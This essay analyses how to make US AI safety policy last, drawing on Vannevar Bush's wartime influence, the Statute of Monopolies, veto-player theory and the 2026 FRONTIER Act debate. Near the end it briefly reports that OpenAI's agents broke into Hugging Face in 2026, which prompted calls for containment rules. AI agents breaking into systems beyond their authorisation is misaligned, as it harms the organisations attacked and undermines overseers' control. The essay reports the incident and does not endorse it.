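Some officials complained that Bush had gone around established channels to grab money and authority. Thirty years later he agreed that he had, and called it "the only way in which a broad program could be launched rapidly". He was defending his own conduct, but the dates support him. The military had not agreed on what weapons it needed, and a committee that officers could safely ignore would have achieved little, so Bush needed them to know that the president listened to him.

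Bush kept it through most of the war. In November 1941, he sent Roosevelt a report on the prospects for a uranium bomb. Roosevelt replied eight weeks later in a handwritten note, which Atomic Archive quotes, approving the report and suggesting that Bush keep it in his own safe. Roosevelt also gave him more freedom than most officials get. Bush said that the president "backed me up completely, and he left me alone".

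Bush's position became less personal in one respect in June 1941, when Roosevelt created a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, with Bush as director. According to the same wiki's *Office of Scientific Research and Development*, the new office received its money directly from Congress, whereas the first committee had relied on the president's discretionary funds.

### What Bush lost under Truman

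Bush began planning for peacetime while Roosevelt was alive. Since 1942, Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia had been introducing bills to create a national science agency that would answer to elected politicians and spread its grants across the country. Bush wanted the money to go to the best scientists wherever they worked. Mazuzan writes in *The National Science Foundation* that Bush manoeuvred to have Roosevelt ask him for a report on the subject, partly to counter Kilgore. Roosevelt died before the report was ready, so Bush delivered *Science—The Endless Frontier* to Harry Truman. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* describes a colder reception than Bush had expected.

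The worst fight was over who would control the agency. Bush wanted a part-time board, dominated by scientists, to choose the director. Congress passed a bill along those lines in 1947, and Truman vetoed it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he objected that the director would be "insulated from the President by two layers of part time boards". He also pointed out that most board members would work for institutions that could apply for the grants.

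The bill would have made permanent something close to the independence Bush had during the war. Roosevelt had taken little risk in granting it, because he gave it to one man he trusted and could take it back. Congress was asking Truman to give it for good to 24 people he could not effectively hold responsible.

Truman also had his own trusted people. *Inventing US Science Policy* (Blanpied, 1998) recounts that Truman rejected Bush's proposal and turned to one of his aides to design a science policy. Bush chaired the military's research board for two years and left in 1948. *Vannevear Bush Resigns* (Physics Today, 1948) reports that in his resignation letter he gave the reason as a reasonable rotation of civilian members.

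Bush still had some influence. By his own account, which Wiesner quotes, he persuaded Truman not to veto the next bill by arguing that the board would shield the president from people seeking favours. Truman signed the bill on 10 May 1950. It let the president appoint both the director and the board. Bush asked Truman to leave him off the board, because "people are getting tired of seeing this guy Bush run things".

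Much of the five-year delay probably would have happened even if Roosevelt had lived. He might well have objected to a director he could not appoint. Congress was also divided over patents, the geographical spread of grants and whether to include the social sciences. Truman wanted a foundation too, and said in his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950) that there had never been significant disagreement about the goal. Losing Roosevelt as a patron better explains why Bush failed to get his own version of the foundation than why it came so late.

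The delay weakened the foundation. By 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the Navy and the National Institutes of Health had taken over much of the work Bush had intended for a single agency. His report had proposed $33.5 million for the foundation's first year, but Mazuzan records that Congress gave it $3.5 million for its first real budget.

Bush had always meant the wartime office to be temporary, and it closed in December 1947. The arrangement he won in ten minutes had lasted about seven and a half years, which was long enough for the emergency. The foundation, which took five years to create, has lasted more than 75.

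### Musk as a hoped-for ally

In late 2024 some advocates of AI safety hoped that Elon Musk would give them access of this kind to Trump. They had reasons. Musk had warned about AI for a decade and had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 in the name of preventing a runaway superintelligence. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk also gave more than $100 million to a political committee supporting Trump, according to Goldman (2024), in *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?*

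People said openly what they hoped for:

- Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that "it will make a big difference whether Trump will listen more to Elon" or to opponents of regulation.
- The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* called Musk the "most prominent AI safety advocate close to Trump".
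- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, imagined Trump choosing leaders for the government's AI Safety Institute. He told Goldman that Trump could turn to Musk and ask, "Who do you want to bring in?"

Others saw the problems just as early. Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) pointed out that Musk now owned an AI company, xAI, so self-interest might come to shape his views on regulation more than philosophy did. It also warned that Trump's favours were "fickle". A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter complained that the newsletter should have disclosed that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, was an adviser to xAI.

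Musk's months with Trump did little for safety policy. The Washington Examiner's *What next for artificial intelligence after the Trump-Musk blowup* credits the technologists who came into government with him, including Sacks, with dismantling Biden's approach to AI and stopping a planned expansion of export controls. That commentary probably gives Musk too much credit, because Sacks had his own ties to Trump and the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Biden's order. But evidence that Musk helped safety policy is hard to find. In April 2025, when Musk was apparently about to leave, Hausenloy (2025) said only that he "might have been one of the more moderating influences" on Trump over AI.

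Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025 over a tax and spending bill, not over AI safety. Less than a month later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had a long private meeting with Trump at his New Jersey golf course. Trump then introduced him to donors as "a very brilliant man" and said, "I hope he's right about AI." Jacobs, in *Sam Altman steps into political power vacuum after Musk breaks with Trump*, presents this as Altman taking Musk's place, though Altman had been gaining influence for months. In January he had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres that reportedly surprised Musk.

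By May 2026 Musk could reach Trump again. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke to Trump between the night before the planned signing and the next morning. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, which relies on The Washington Post and Politico, says they warned him that the reviews could slow AI development. Musk denied having pressed Trump. One unnamed source told Axios that the delay was mainly because Trump himself "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

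OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. If the reports about Musk are right, he and OpenAI had switched sides on regulation since the fight over SB 1047, which he supported and OpenAI opposed. In that case, someone who chose between Musk and Altman in 2024 by their records on regulation would have picked the wrong ally for 2026.

Musk was back at the White House in September. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists him among the executives who met Trump for the Accord, which xAI signed. His presence is weak evidence that he has returned to his earlier views, because an opponent of government testing could comfortably sign an arrangement that Trump praised for its "tremendous self-policing" (quoted by Basu).

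### Losing favour and wanting something else

Musk's record illustrates two separate risks of relying on a leader's confidant. The first is that the confidant loses the leader's favour, as Musk did in June 2025 in a quarrel that AI safety advocates had no part in and could not have prevented. The second is that the confidant keeps the leader's favour but uses it for another purpose, as Musk reportedly did in May 2026.

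When a confidant loses the leader's favour, the policy loses a supporter. A confidant who wants something else can become an opponent, and the people who helped build up his influence have made him a stronger one. Reconciling with the leader restores that influence, which gives the policy its supporter back if he still favours it but can strengthen the opposition if he doesn't.

Bush and Musk had very different interests. Bush ran the committee he had proposed, so he benefited if it succeeded. Musk owned a company whose models the government would have tested, and he was a bitter rival of Altman, whose company supported the tests. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reports that Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial on 28 April 2026 and that he lost. None of this proves what motivated him, since a person can sincerely fear superintelligence and still think a particular testing scheme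 is useless. But his commercial interest was plain in November 2024, and it was a better guide to what he reportedly did later than his speeches about the dangers of AI.

Bush also had interests of his own. He wanted scientists to control public money for science, which Truman saw as a conflict of interest. This had mattered little during the war because Roosevelt trusted Bush.

### Whether several confidants are safer than one

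Defenders of this approach can answer that nobody should rely on a single friend. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter wrote that Musk was "not alone" and listed six other people around Trump who had expressed worries about AI:

- Robert F. Kennedy Jr., his choice for health secretary
- Tulsi Gabbard, his choice for director of national intelligence
- Mike Waltz, his choice for national security adviser
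- Vivek Ramaswamy, who was to run a government efficiency drive with Musk
- Tucker Carlson, the broadcaster
- Ivanka Trump, his daughter

Relying on several allies seems safer than relying on one. Suppose each of three allies has an even chance of losing favour within two years. If their fortunes are independent, the chance that all three lose it is only one in eight.

Five of the people on the list, counting Musk, had government jobs or were about to get them, and four of the five had left by October 2026. Ramaswamy left on the day Trump took office. Waltz and Musk left their posts in May 2025, and Jay Clayton now has the post that Gabbard held. The two officials who reportedly did most for testing in 2026, Bessent and Wiles, were not on the list. Searching old interviews for quotable remarks about AI turned out to be a poor way to find allies. Officials whose own departments faced the danger,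 as Bessent's did after Mythos, were better prospects.

Having several allies seems to have helped in June 2026. Bessent and Wiles were still in their jobs after Sacks's call, and Trump soon signed a weaker order. If they had a part in that, having several allies meant that one lost argument did not end the matter. But the other side can have the same protection. Musk and his allies also had support among officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office, according to Semafor. When both sides have several people close to the president, policy can end up "dependent on whomever the president happened to talk to last", as Frazier and Rozenshtein put it.

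Having several confidants also doesn't protect against losing the leader, because they all lose him at once. Hopkins and Bush both lost their patron when Roosevelt died in April 1945. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and people who want AI testing to continue after that will need support that does not depend on knowing him.

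## The case for statutes and standing bodies

The AI testing order of June 2026 will last only as long as presidents want to keep it. People who want AI safety commitments in law argue from this weakness:

1. A promise that its maker can revoke alone is worth little to the people who must rely on it.
2. Revoking a promise becomes harder when other people have to agree.
3. A statute requires that agreement, and a standing body, with its own staff, budget and legal duties, keeps applying the statute after its authors have left.
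4. So AI safety commitments belong in statutes, with standing bodies to carry them out.

Voluntary promises have some value. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that they match what the companies tell Congress and regulators. Lawyers would have little reason to give that advice if pledges had no consequences. The claim about standing bodies is easier to doubt, because the leader may choose who runs them.

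### Why an honest promise can fail

A promise can fail even if the leader who made it is sincere, keeps the same advisers and learns nothing new. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that once people have acted on an announced policy, carrying it out may no longer be the government's best choice. They called this problem time inconsistency. Patents were one of their examples. A government that wants inventions promises inventors a temporary monopoly, but once an invention exists, the public would gain more from free copying. Inventors who expect the government to break its promise will invent less.

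The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a government announces that it will hold back any new model that hackers could easily misuse. The developer can prevent misuse by spending $1 billion on safeguards. If it skips that work and the government holds back the model, the developer loses $3 billion. (All the figures are invented.)

The developer skips the work on safeguards and finishes the model, so the government has to choose again. Holding the model back would cost the country $2 billion in lost business, while releasing it would cause $1.5 billion in expected damage. Release now costs less, so the government breaks its promise. The developer skipped the work because it could predict this choice. The country suffers $1.5 billion in expected damage that $1 billion of work would have prevented.

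Now suppose that breaking the promise would cost the government more than half a billion dollars, because it would have to push a bill through Congress or fight in court. The government would then hold the model back. The developer knows this and spends $1 billion on safeguards to avoid losing $3 billion, so the government never has to carry out its threat. Even if enforcement is uncertain, the safeguards are worth buying whenever its chance is above one in three.

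Time inconsistency is a different problem from policy volatility, since nobody in this example changed their mind or took a phone call from a friend. Court politics probably makes time inconsistency worse, because the burden of keeping a safety promise falls at a known moment on a few companies whose heads may be able to call the leader, while the people who would suffer from an attack on a power grid do not yet know who they are.

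Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that are slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that take effect only after two years. That delay would suit AI badly if the models a rule was written for were obsolete before it took effect. But the case for making rules hard to change still applies to any safety rule that asks companies to spend money now in return for promised treatment later.

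### The Statute of Monopolies

Four centuries ago, England tried to replace a ruler's promises about technology with a law. A patent was then an open letter from the monarch granting a right. Elizabeth I used patents partly to attract foreign craftsmen who would bring new trades to England. She also gave courtiers patents for the sole right to sell goods that others had been making for years. This let her reward service without spending her own money, since buyers paid through higher prices. For example, Edward Darcy, a groom of her privy chamber, held a monopoly on playing cards.

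Members of Parliament attacked the monopoly system in 1601. When one read out a list of monopolies, another, William Hakewill, asked whether bread was on it. Elizabeth promised reform, cancelled some of the worst patents and allowed the courts to test the others. The House of Commons accepted her promise and dropped its bill.

Her successor, James I, declared in 1610 that monopolies were against the law, but he kept granting them, so neither monarch's assurances lasted. Sir Giles Mompesson, who was related by marriage to the king's favourite, George Villiers, obtained control over the licensing of inns and used it to extract money from innkeepers. Parliament impeached him in 1621, and he fled abroad.

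The Statute of Monopolies of 1624 declared monopolies void, with exceptions, and sent disputes about them to the ordinary courts. Anyone harmed by an unlawful monopoly could sue for three times the damage. The Crown could still grant patents for new inventions, but only to the "true and first inventor" and for no more than 14 years. This preserved an incentive to invent while removing courtiers' legal basis for taking over an existing trade.

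But the statute had wide exceptions. It did not apply to the privileges of towns and trading companies, or to printing, gunpowder and several grants to named people. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 to 1640 and needed to replace the money it would otherwise have voted him. His government could not openly sell the soap trade to a courtier, so in the early 1630s it chartered a company whose promoters claimed to have a new way of making soap. They agreed to pay the king for every ton. Independent soapmakers who kept working faced fines and prison. In 1637 London's soapmakers offered the king more and bought the privilege themselves. Historians put the Crown's income from monopolies at roughly £100,000 a year by the end of the decade.

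Charles could do this because he controlled most of the people who might have stopped him. The soapmakers' case went to the Star Chamber, where the king's councillors sat as judges, and he could dismiss the judges of the ordinary courts. Parliament could not complain because he did not summon it. The statute remained in force but went largely unused for a decade.

The law still had some effect. Charles's officials had to present a sale of privileges as a company with an invention, which an absolute ruler would not have needed to do. When Parliament met again in 1640, it cancelled many of the monopolies, and it abolished the Star Chamber the following year. Australian patent law still refers to the clause on inventions when defining what an inventor can patent. But the law could not work as written until there were judges and a legislature that the king did not control.

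### Limits on the Crown after 1688

England got both after the revolution of 1688, in which William and Mary replaced James II. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economic historian Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, is the best-known account of what followed. The Stuart kings had a poor record with their creditors, and in 1672 Charles II had stopped most repayments to the bankers who lent to him. After the revolution, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to tax, and Parliament met every year. An act of 1701 prevented monarchs from dismissing judges at will.

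North and Weingast argued that the Crown could borrow far more after it accepted limits on its power, because lenders had more trust in a government whose monarch could no longer break a bargain alone. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1739.

The main historical objection concerns timing. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution, and that wars affected them more than reforms did. Gregory Clark had earlier found no visible break in private returns on land around 1688, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure.

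These findings weaken the claim that new institutions quickly made the government's promises credible, but do not refute it, because lenders provided far more money after 1688, even if they charged high interest at first. If lenders took 40 years to trust Parliament, an AI law passed next year may not convince companies for some time. Companies will want to see a government enforce the law even when that is inconvenient.

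### How many people have to agree

North and Weingast described one country, while George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) gives a general theory of why policy is harder to change under some governments than others. More veto players can make change harder, but Tsebelis stressed that the distance between their preferences also matters.

Suppose AI safety rules run from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict), and the present law stands at 5. The president wants 2, the House of Representatives wants 4 and the Senate wants 8. Each of these veto players accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to what that player wants. A president who could act alone would move the law to 2. If all three must agree, the law stays at 5, because the president and the House want looser rules while the Senate wants stricter ones.

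An election then moves the Senate's preferred position from 8 to 3. All three now want looser rules, and they can agree on 4. The constitution still requires all three to consent, but this no longer protects the existing rules. An extra veto player may also add no protection. Before the election, the House's preferred position lay between the president's and the Senate's, so those two would have blocked each other even without the House.

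Veto players make laws harder to pass as well as harder to repeal. If there is no safety law and the president wants none, Congress can pass one only by overriding a veto. American advocates of AI testing are in roughly this position.

In *Political Institutions and Policy Volatility* (2004), the management scholar Witold Henisz compared countries and found that policy was less volatile where constraints on the executive were stronger. His index of constraints runs from 0, where the executive faces no effective check, to 1. It rises with the number of independent branches that can veto a change, though each additional veto point adds less than the one before. It also accounts for whether the same party controls those branches and how divided each legislature is.

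That is useful support for the theory, but it has limits. Henisz studied economic policy, and countries with strong checks also differ from others in ways that are hard to control for. An index of a whole country's constitution can also fail to show how its leader makes a particular decision. The United States has strong constitutional checks, but its AI policy changed repeatedly between 2023 and 2026 because presidents used instruments that avoided them. A country gets the stability that Henisz measured only when its leaders have to make policy through the institutions that check them.

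### The Great American AI Act

The most serious recent attempt to use that route in Congress began on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed the testing order. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names four other members who joined them, for a total of three from each party. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties". Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft was meant to collect comments before a bill was introduced.

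#### A legal basis for CAISI

The draft would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a basis in law. The executive branch created the centre, and Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop, a government technology news site. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was therefore able to rename it in 2025 without a vote in Congress.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It would also have let CAISI charge fees to auditors and large developers, and pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows. Congress had given CAISI no more than $10 million for fiscal 2026.

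An authorisation only permits spending, however, and Congress must still approve the money each year. The sum was also in dispute. In late June, the House science committee unanimously approved a separate Obernolte bill that would make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed.

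#### Licensed auditors

The draft's most original provision concerned outside auditors, which it called independent verification organizations. It worked in four steps:

1. CAISI licenses the auditors, and can withdraw a licence if an auditor loses its independence or uses obsolete methods.
2. Each developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hires a licensed auditor.
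3. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough.
4. The auditor reports to CAISI, and state attorneys general can ask to receive the reports too.

The White House Accord also asks companies to hire auditors, but no licensing body would check those auditors' independence. Audits should also assess whether a company's plan is good enough, since a company could otherwise pass by faithfully following a weak one. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* rated the draft above a recent Illinois law for this reason. It also noted that the June text did not require companies to follow auditors' recommendations, although a Trahan aide said the final bill would.

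The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) sets a rather loose standard, under which risk control is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use that standard to justify a good deal of danger, and an auditor would have to judge medical forecasts as well as safeguards.

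#### The price of agreement

In return for these federal rules, the draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws, such as those on negligence, would still have applied.

Preemption divided people who otherwise wanted regulation. Transformer called the draft the best AI safety bill yet, but reported that many AI safety groups opposed it, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI. Critics feared that the preemption clause would block some child-safety laws and stop states from strengthening their own rules for frontier models. Some senior Republicans thought the clause was too narrow. The policy writer Anton Leicht thought preemption was worth accepting because the bill would start building federal capacity immediately,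 while waiting for a friendlier Congress would lose time. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reports opposition from industry and labour groups.

Tsebelis's theory would predict this. Anyone whose agreement is necessary can ask for something in return, so the process that makes a statute hard to repeal also changes what goes into it. Leicht's argument is strongest if the federal audits would start quickly and last beyond the three years, and weaker if a hostile administration could leave them unused while the states were unable to act.

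#### The FRONTIER Act and its prospects

In July the sponsors moved the provisions on frontier models into a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The table compares the draft with the bill, using the sponsors' summaries.

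| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Who chooses that official | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Outside checks | Audits of developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yearly compliance audits for large developers, plus continuing risk assessments for the largest |
| State laws | Overrides laws on developing AI models for three years | Overrides a narrower set of safety laws, with no stated end date |
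| Whistleblowers | Protects them from retaliation | No protection |

The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office also describes a new emergency power that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, but the secretary could renew a final order with a new finding. The developer could challenge the order in court, and Congress would receive a copy.

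Under the bill, no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way. If Lutnick had cited this kind of emergency when he restricted Anthropic's models in June, the rule would have given the company a deadline and a judge. But he used export controls, and the bill might not stop a future secretary from using them and giving a different reason.

In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, called the reduced bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the revision but objected to the remaining preemption and to the loss of whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that without this protection, employees could report an incident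 to the Under Secretary but could still lose their jobs for it.

Both versions leave much to the Commerce Secretary. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, while the secretary alone would choose the one who heads the new office. The July bill never mentions CAISI either. Although the office would have a mandate in statute, a secretary who disliked the law could appoint someone who licensed weak auditors or was slow to license any.

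The sponsors did guard against the problem Charles I's critics faced, that the ruler controlled everyone who could enforce the law. State attorneys general could ask to receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. Most of them are elected, and a president cannot dismiss any of them. State enforcement is probably the best protection in either text against a hostile administration, though it depends on states having the staff and political will to sue a large AI company.

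Congress has moved slowly. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language in the FRONTIER Act on containing AI systems and for a committee vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By the middle of that month, none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

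Transformer had expected House Democrats to resist giving Republicans a victory before the November elections. WilmerHale describes the result as a Democratic wave and expects more congressional scrutiny of AI companies from January. Democrats no longer have that reason to wait, but they may want a stricter bill than Republicans would accept. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Trump can also veto any bill the next Congress passes.

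## The case for building organised support

A statute needs people who can and will defend it. The critics of Charles I had a law on their side but no Parliament or independent judges to enforce it. People who favour building organised support argue that a policy lasts when powerful groups want to keep it, and that its legal form often only reflects how strong those groups were when they asked for it. If they are right, an executive order with powerful defenders can outlast the president who signed it, and advocates of AI safety should worry less about drafting bills and more about finding people who would lose something if the rules disappeared.

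### Why weak groups get orders and strong groups get statutes

The political scientist David Foster (2024), in *Persistent unilateral action*, turned this view into a mathematical model. It has a president, a Congress that behaves like its typical member, and two interest groups, one that wants a policy change and one that wants to prevent it. At first the president favours the change and Congress does not. Later a new president takes office who opposes the change as much as Congress does, which makes it hard for any policy to survive. Under each president, the same things happen:

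1. Both groups spend everything they have on lobbying, campaign contributions or publicity. Each unit of spending moves both Congress and the president one unit towards the spender's side, so only the gap between the groups' budgets matters.
2. Congress decides whether to pass a law, and the president decides whether to sign it.
3. If no law passes, the president can act alone, but can move policy only a limited distance.

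A policy adopted under one president can change groups' budgets under the next. This is an example of policy feedback, in which a policy strengthens or weakens the groups that will later defend or attack it.

AI can serve as an example, though Foster does not discuss it. Suppose 0 stands for the present rules and higher numbers for stricter ones. Congress would like −1 and the first president would like +1, but an executive order can reach only 0.5. Opponents of strict rules have 2 units to spend and supporters have 3. (Most of these figures come from one of Foster's own illustrations, with the scale reversed.)

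The supporters outspend their opponents by 1, which moves Congress from −1 to 0. Congress is content with the current rules and passes nothing. The president signs an order at 0.5, the most he can do alone. His successor and Congress then both start from −1. If the budgets have not changed, the same spending moves both the new president and Congress to 0, and the new president revokes the order.

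Now suppose the order creates businesses that profit from it, so that by the time the new president arrives, supporters have 3.5 units and opponents have 1.5. The gap of 2 moves the new government from −1 to +1, so the government keeps the policy and makes it stricter.

Supporters who start with 4 units do not need an order. Their lead of 2 immediately moves Congress to +1, and Congress passes a statute. The same lead moves the next government to +1, so the statute survives even if it adds nothing to its supporters' budgets.

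The statute in this example is no harder to repeal than the order. It lasts because a group strong enough to get a statute passed is also strong enough to defend it. Foster calls this a selection effect. Hospital patients die more often than people at home, largely because they were already ill when they went in. Similarly, executive orders may end sooner than statutes largely because their supporters were weaker from the start. Foster accepts that statutes can also be harder to repeal in law. But comparing how long orders and statutes last will exaggerate the protection that legal form gives, unless we account for how strong their supporters were.

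### Abortion funding and cannabis

Foster sorts policies by how strong their supporters were at the start and by how much each policy then strengthened those supporters. Supporters who start strong get a lasting statute, however much the policy strengthens them. Supporters who start weak get only executive action. A hostile successor can easily reverse that action if it has strengthened them only a little, but may have to leave it in place if it has strengthened them a lot.

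His example of small feedback is the Mexico City policy, which Ronald Reagan introduced in the 1980s. It denies American money to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Since then, Democratic presidents have rescinded it and Republican presidents have restored it. Both sides of the American abortion debate were well organised before the policy existed, and the clinics that gain or lose the money are abroad and have no votes in American elections. That probably explains why, after four decades of reversals, neither side has become strong enough to end them.

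Federal tolerance of state cannabis markets went differently. In a 2009 memo, Barack Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to prioritise cases against people who followed state medical cannabis laws. Colorado and Washington voted in 2012 to legalise recreational use. Many people expected federal agents or lawsuits to stop them, but a second memo left most enforcement to the states. Cannabis businesses opened, hired people and paid taxes. By 2016 Microsoft was offering state governments software to track sales.

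Attorney General Jeff Sessions, a firm opponent of legalisation, revoked the memos in January 2018. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had not favoured legalisation in 2012, responded by holding up 20 Justice Department nominations. He released them three months later, after the administration promised not to interfere with his state's industry. In January 2020, two years after Sessions revoked the memos, there was still no sign that the department had resumed enforcement.

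Foster's account may give the memos too much credit. Public support for legalisation had been rising for years, and state voters had created the markets. Since 2014 Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical programmes, so a statute already protected part of the industry when Sessions acted. But no such statute protected recreational sales in Colorado, where Gardner's reasons for acting look much like the feedback Foster describes.

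Feedback can also work through the courts. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped Trump from ending an Obama programme that shielded people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. The Chief Justice faulted the government for not considering how much people had come to rely on the programme, for example by starting degrees and careers. This protection is limited, since officials can try again with better reasons.

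### Who would defend AI safety rules

Applying the model to AI means asking who would be richer, safer or more powerful because a safety rule existed. Outside auditors have the most obvious interest, because a law that requires audits guarantees them customers. Companies and nonprofits that evaluate AI models would win contracts. Insurers could use audit results to price cover against AI failures. The NSA and CAISI would gain staff and an early look at new AI models.

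The best defenders of the June 2026 testing order may be banks and power companies, which stand to get early access to powerful models under it. Such companies already employ lobbyists. More organisations are also getting early access. Transformer reported in June that Anthropic had extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more. But these companies might not fight for the order, because Anthropic set up Glasswing without such an order.

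Auditors are not yet much of a lobby. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a June commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulating frontier models, lists assessor institutions among the things a working system needs and warns that most of these do not exist yet. The White House Accord should create some business for auditors. But they profit from compulsory audits whether or not the audits are strict, so they might defend the requirement while letting the standards slip.

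Developers have the most to lose, since a delayed release can give a competitor the lead, and their investors share that loss. But a company that already tests its models carefully loses little when the law makes its competitors do the same, which may be one reason Anthropic favours rules.

Labour unions have interests on both sides. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. But Transformer reports that unions helped defeat restrictions on data centres in four states, where construction jobs were at stake.

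### What voters tell pollsters

Voters would gain protection, and most of them say they want it:

- **More or less regulation:** 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project. Support was 74% among Democrats, 61% among Republicans and 56% among independents.
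- **The pace of development:** 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Writing about the same poll, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.
- **Who should regulate:** 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do it, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).
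- **Testing before release:** 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Kahn took these figures from a May poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules.

The wording of poll questions matters a great deal. Someone who wants "more regulation" may be thinking of electricity bills, fake videos or their job, and may never have heard of frontier model testing. The question about blocking models described them as threats to national security, and few people would want such models released. A question on independent safety benchmarks comes closer to what Congress has been debating, and a large majority favoured making companies meet them, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

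These polls are good evidence that a politician could support testing without angering many voters, but weaker evidence that voters would punish one who opposed it. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranks behind inflation and the economy.

### Campaigners on the right and left

Some of this concern has become organised. Humans First, a conservative group led by the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, produced the letter that Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters sent in May 2026. The signatories compared AI to nuclear systems and aviation. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) quotes their request for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI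 models* also lists people from the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies as signatories.

Advocates got a voluntary review lasting up to 30 days. Foster's model suggests that a group too weak to move Congress would get an executive order, but the first president in the model already agrees with the group, while Trump had to be persuaded. Advocates appealed to the president again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026) called for an investigation, with independent auditors, that would inform "further executive action" on testing and transparency.

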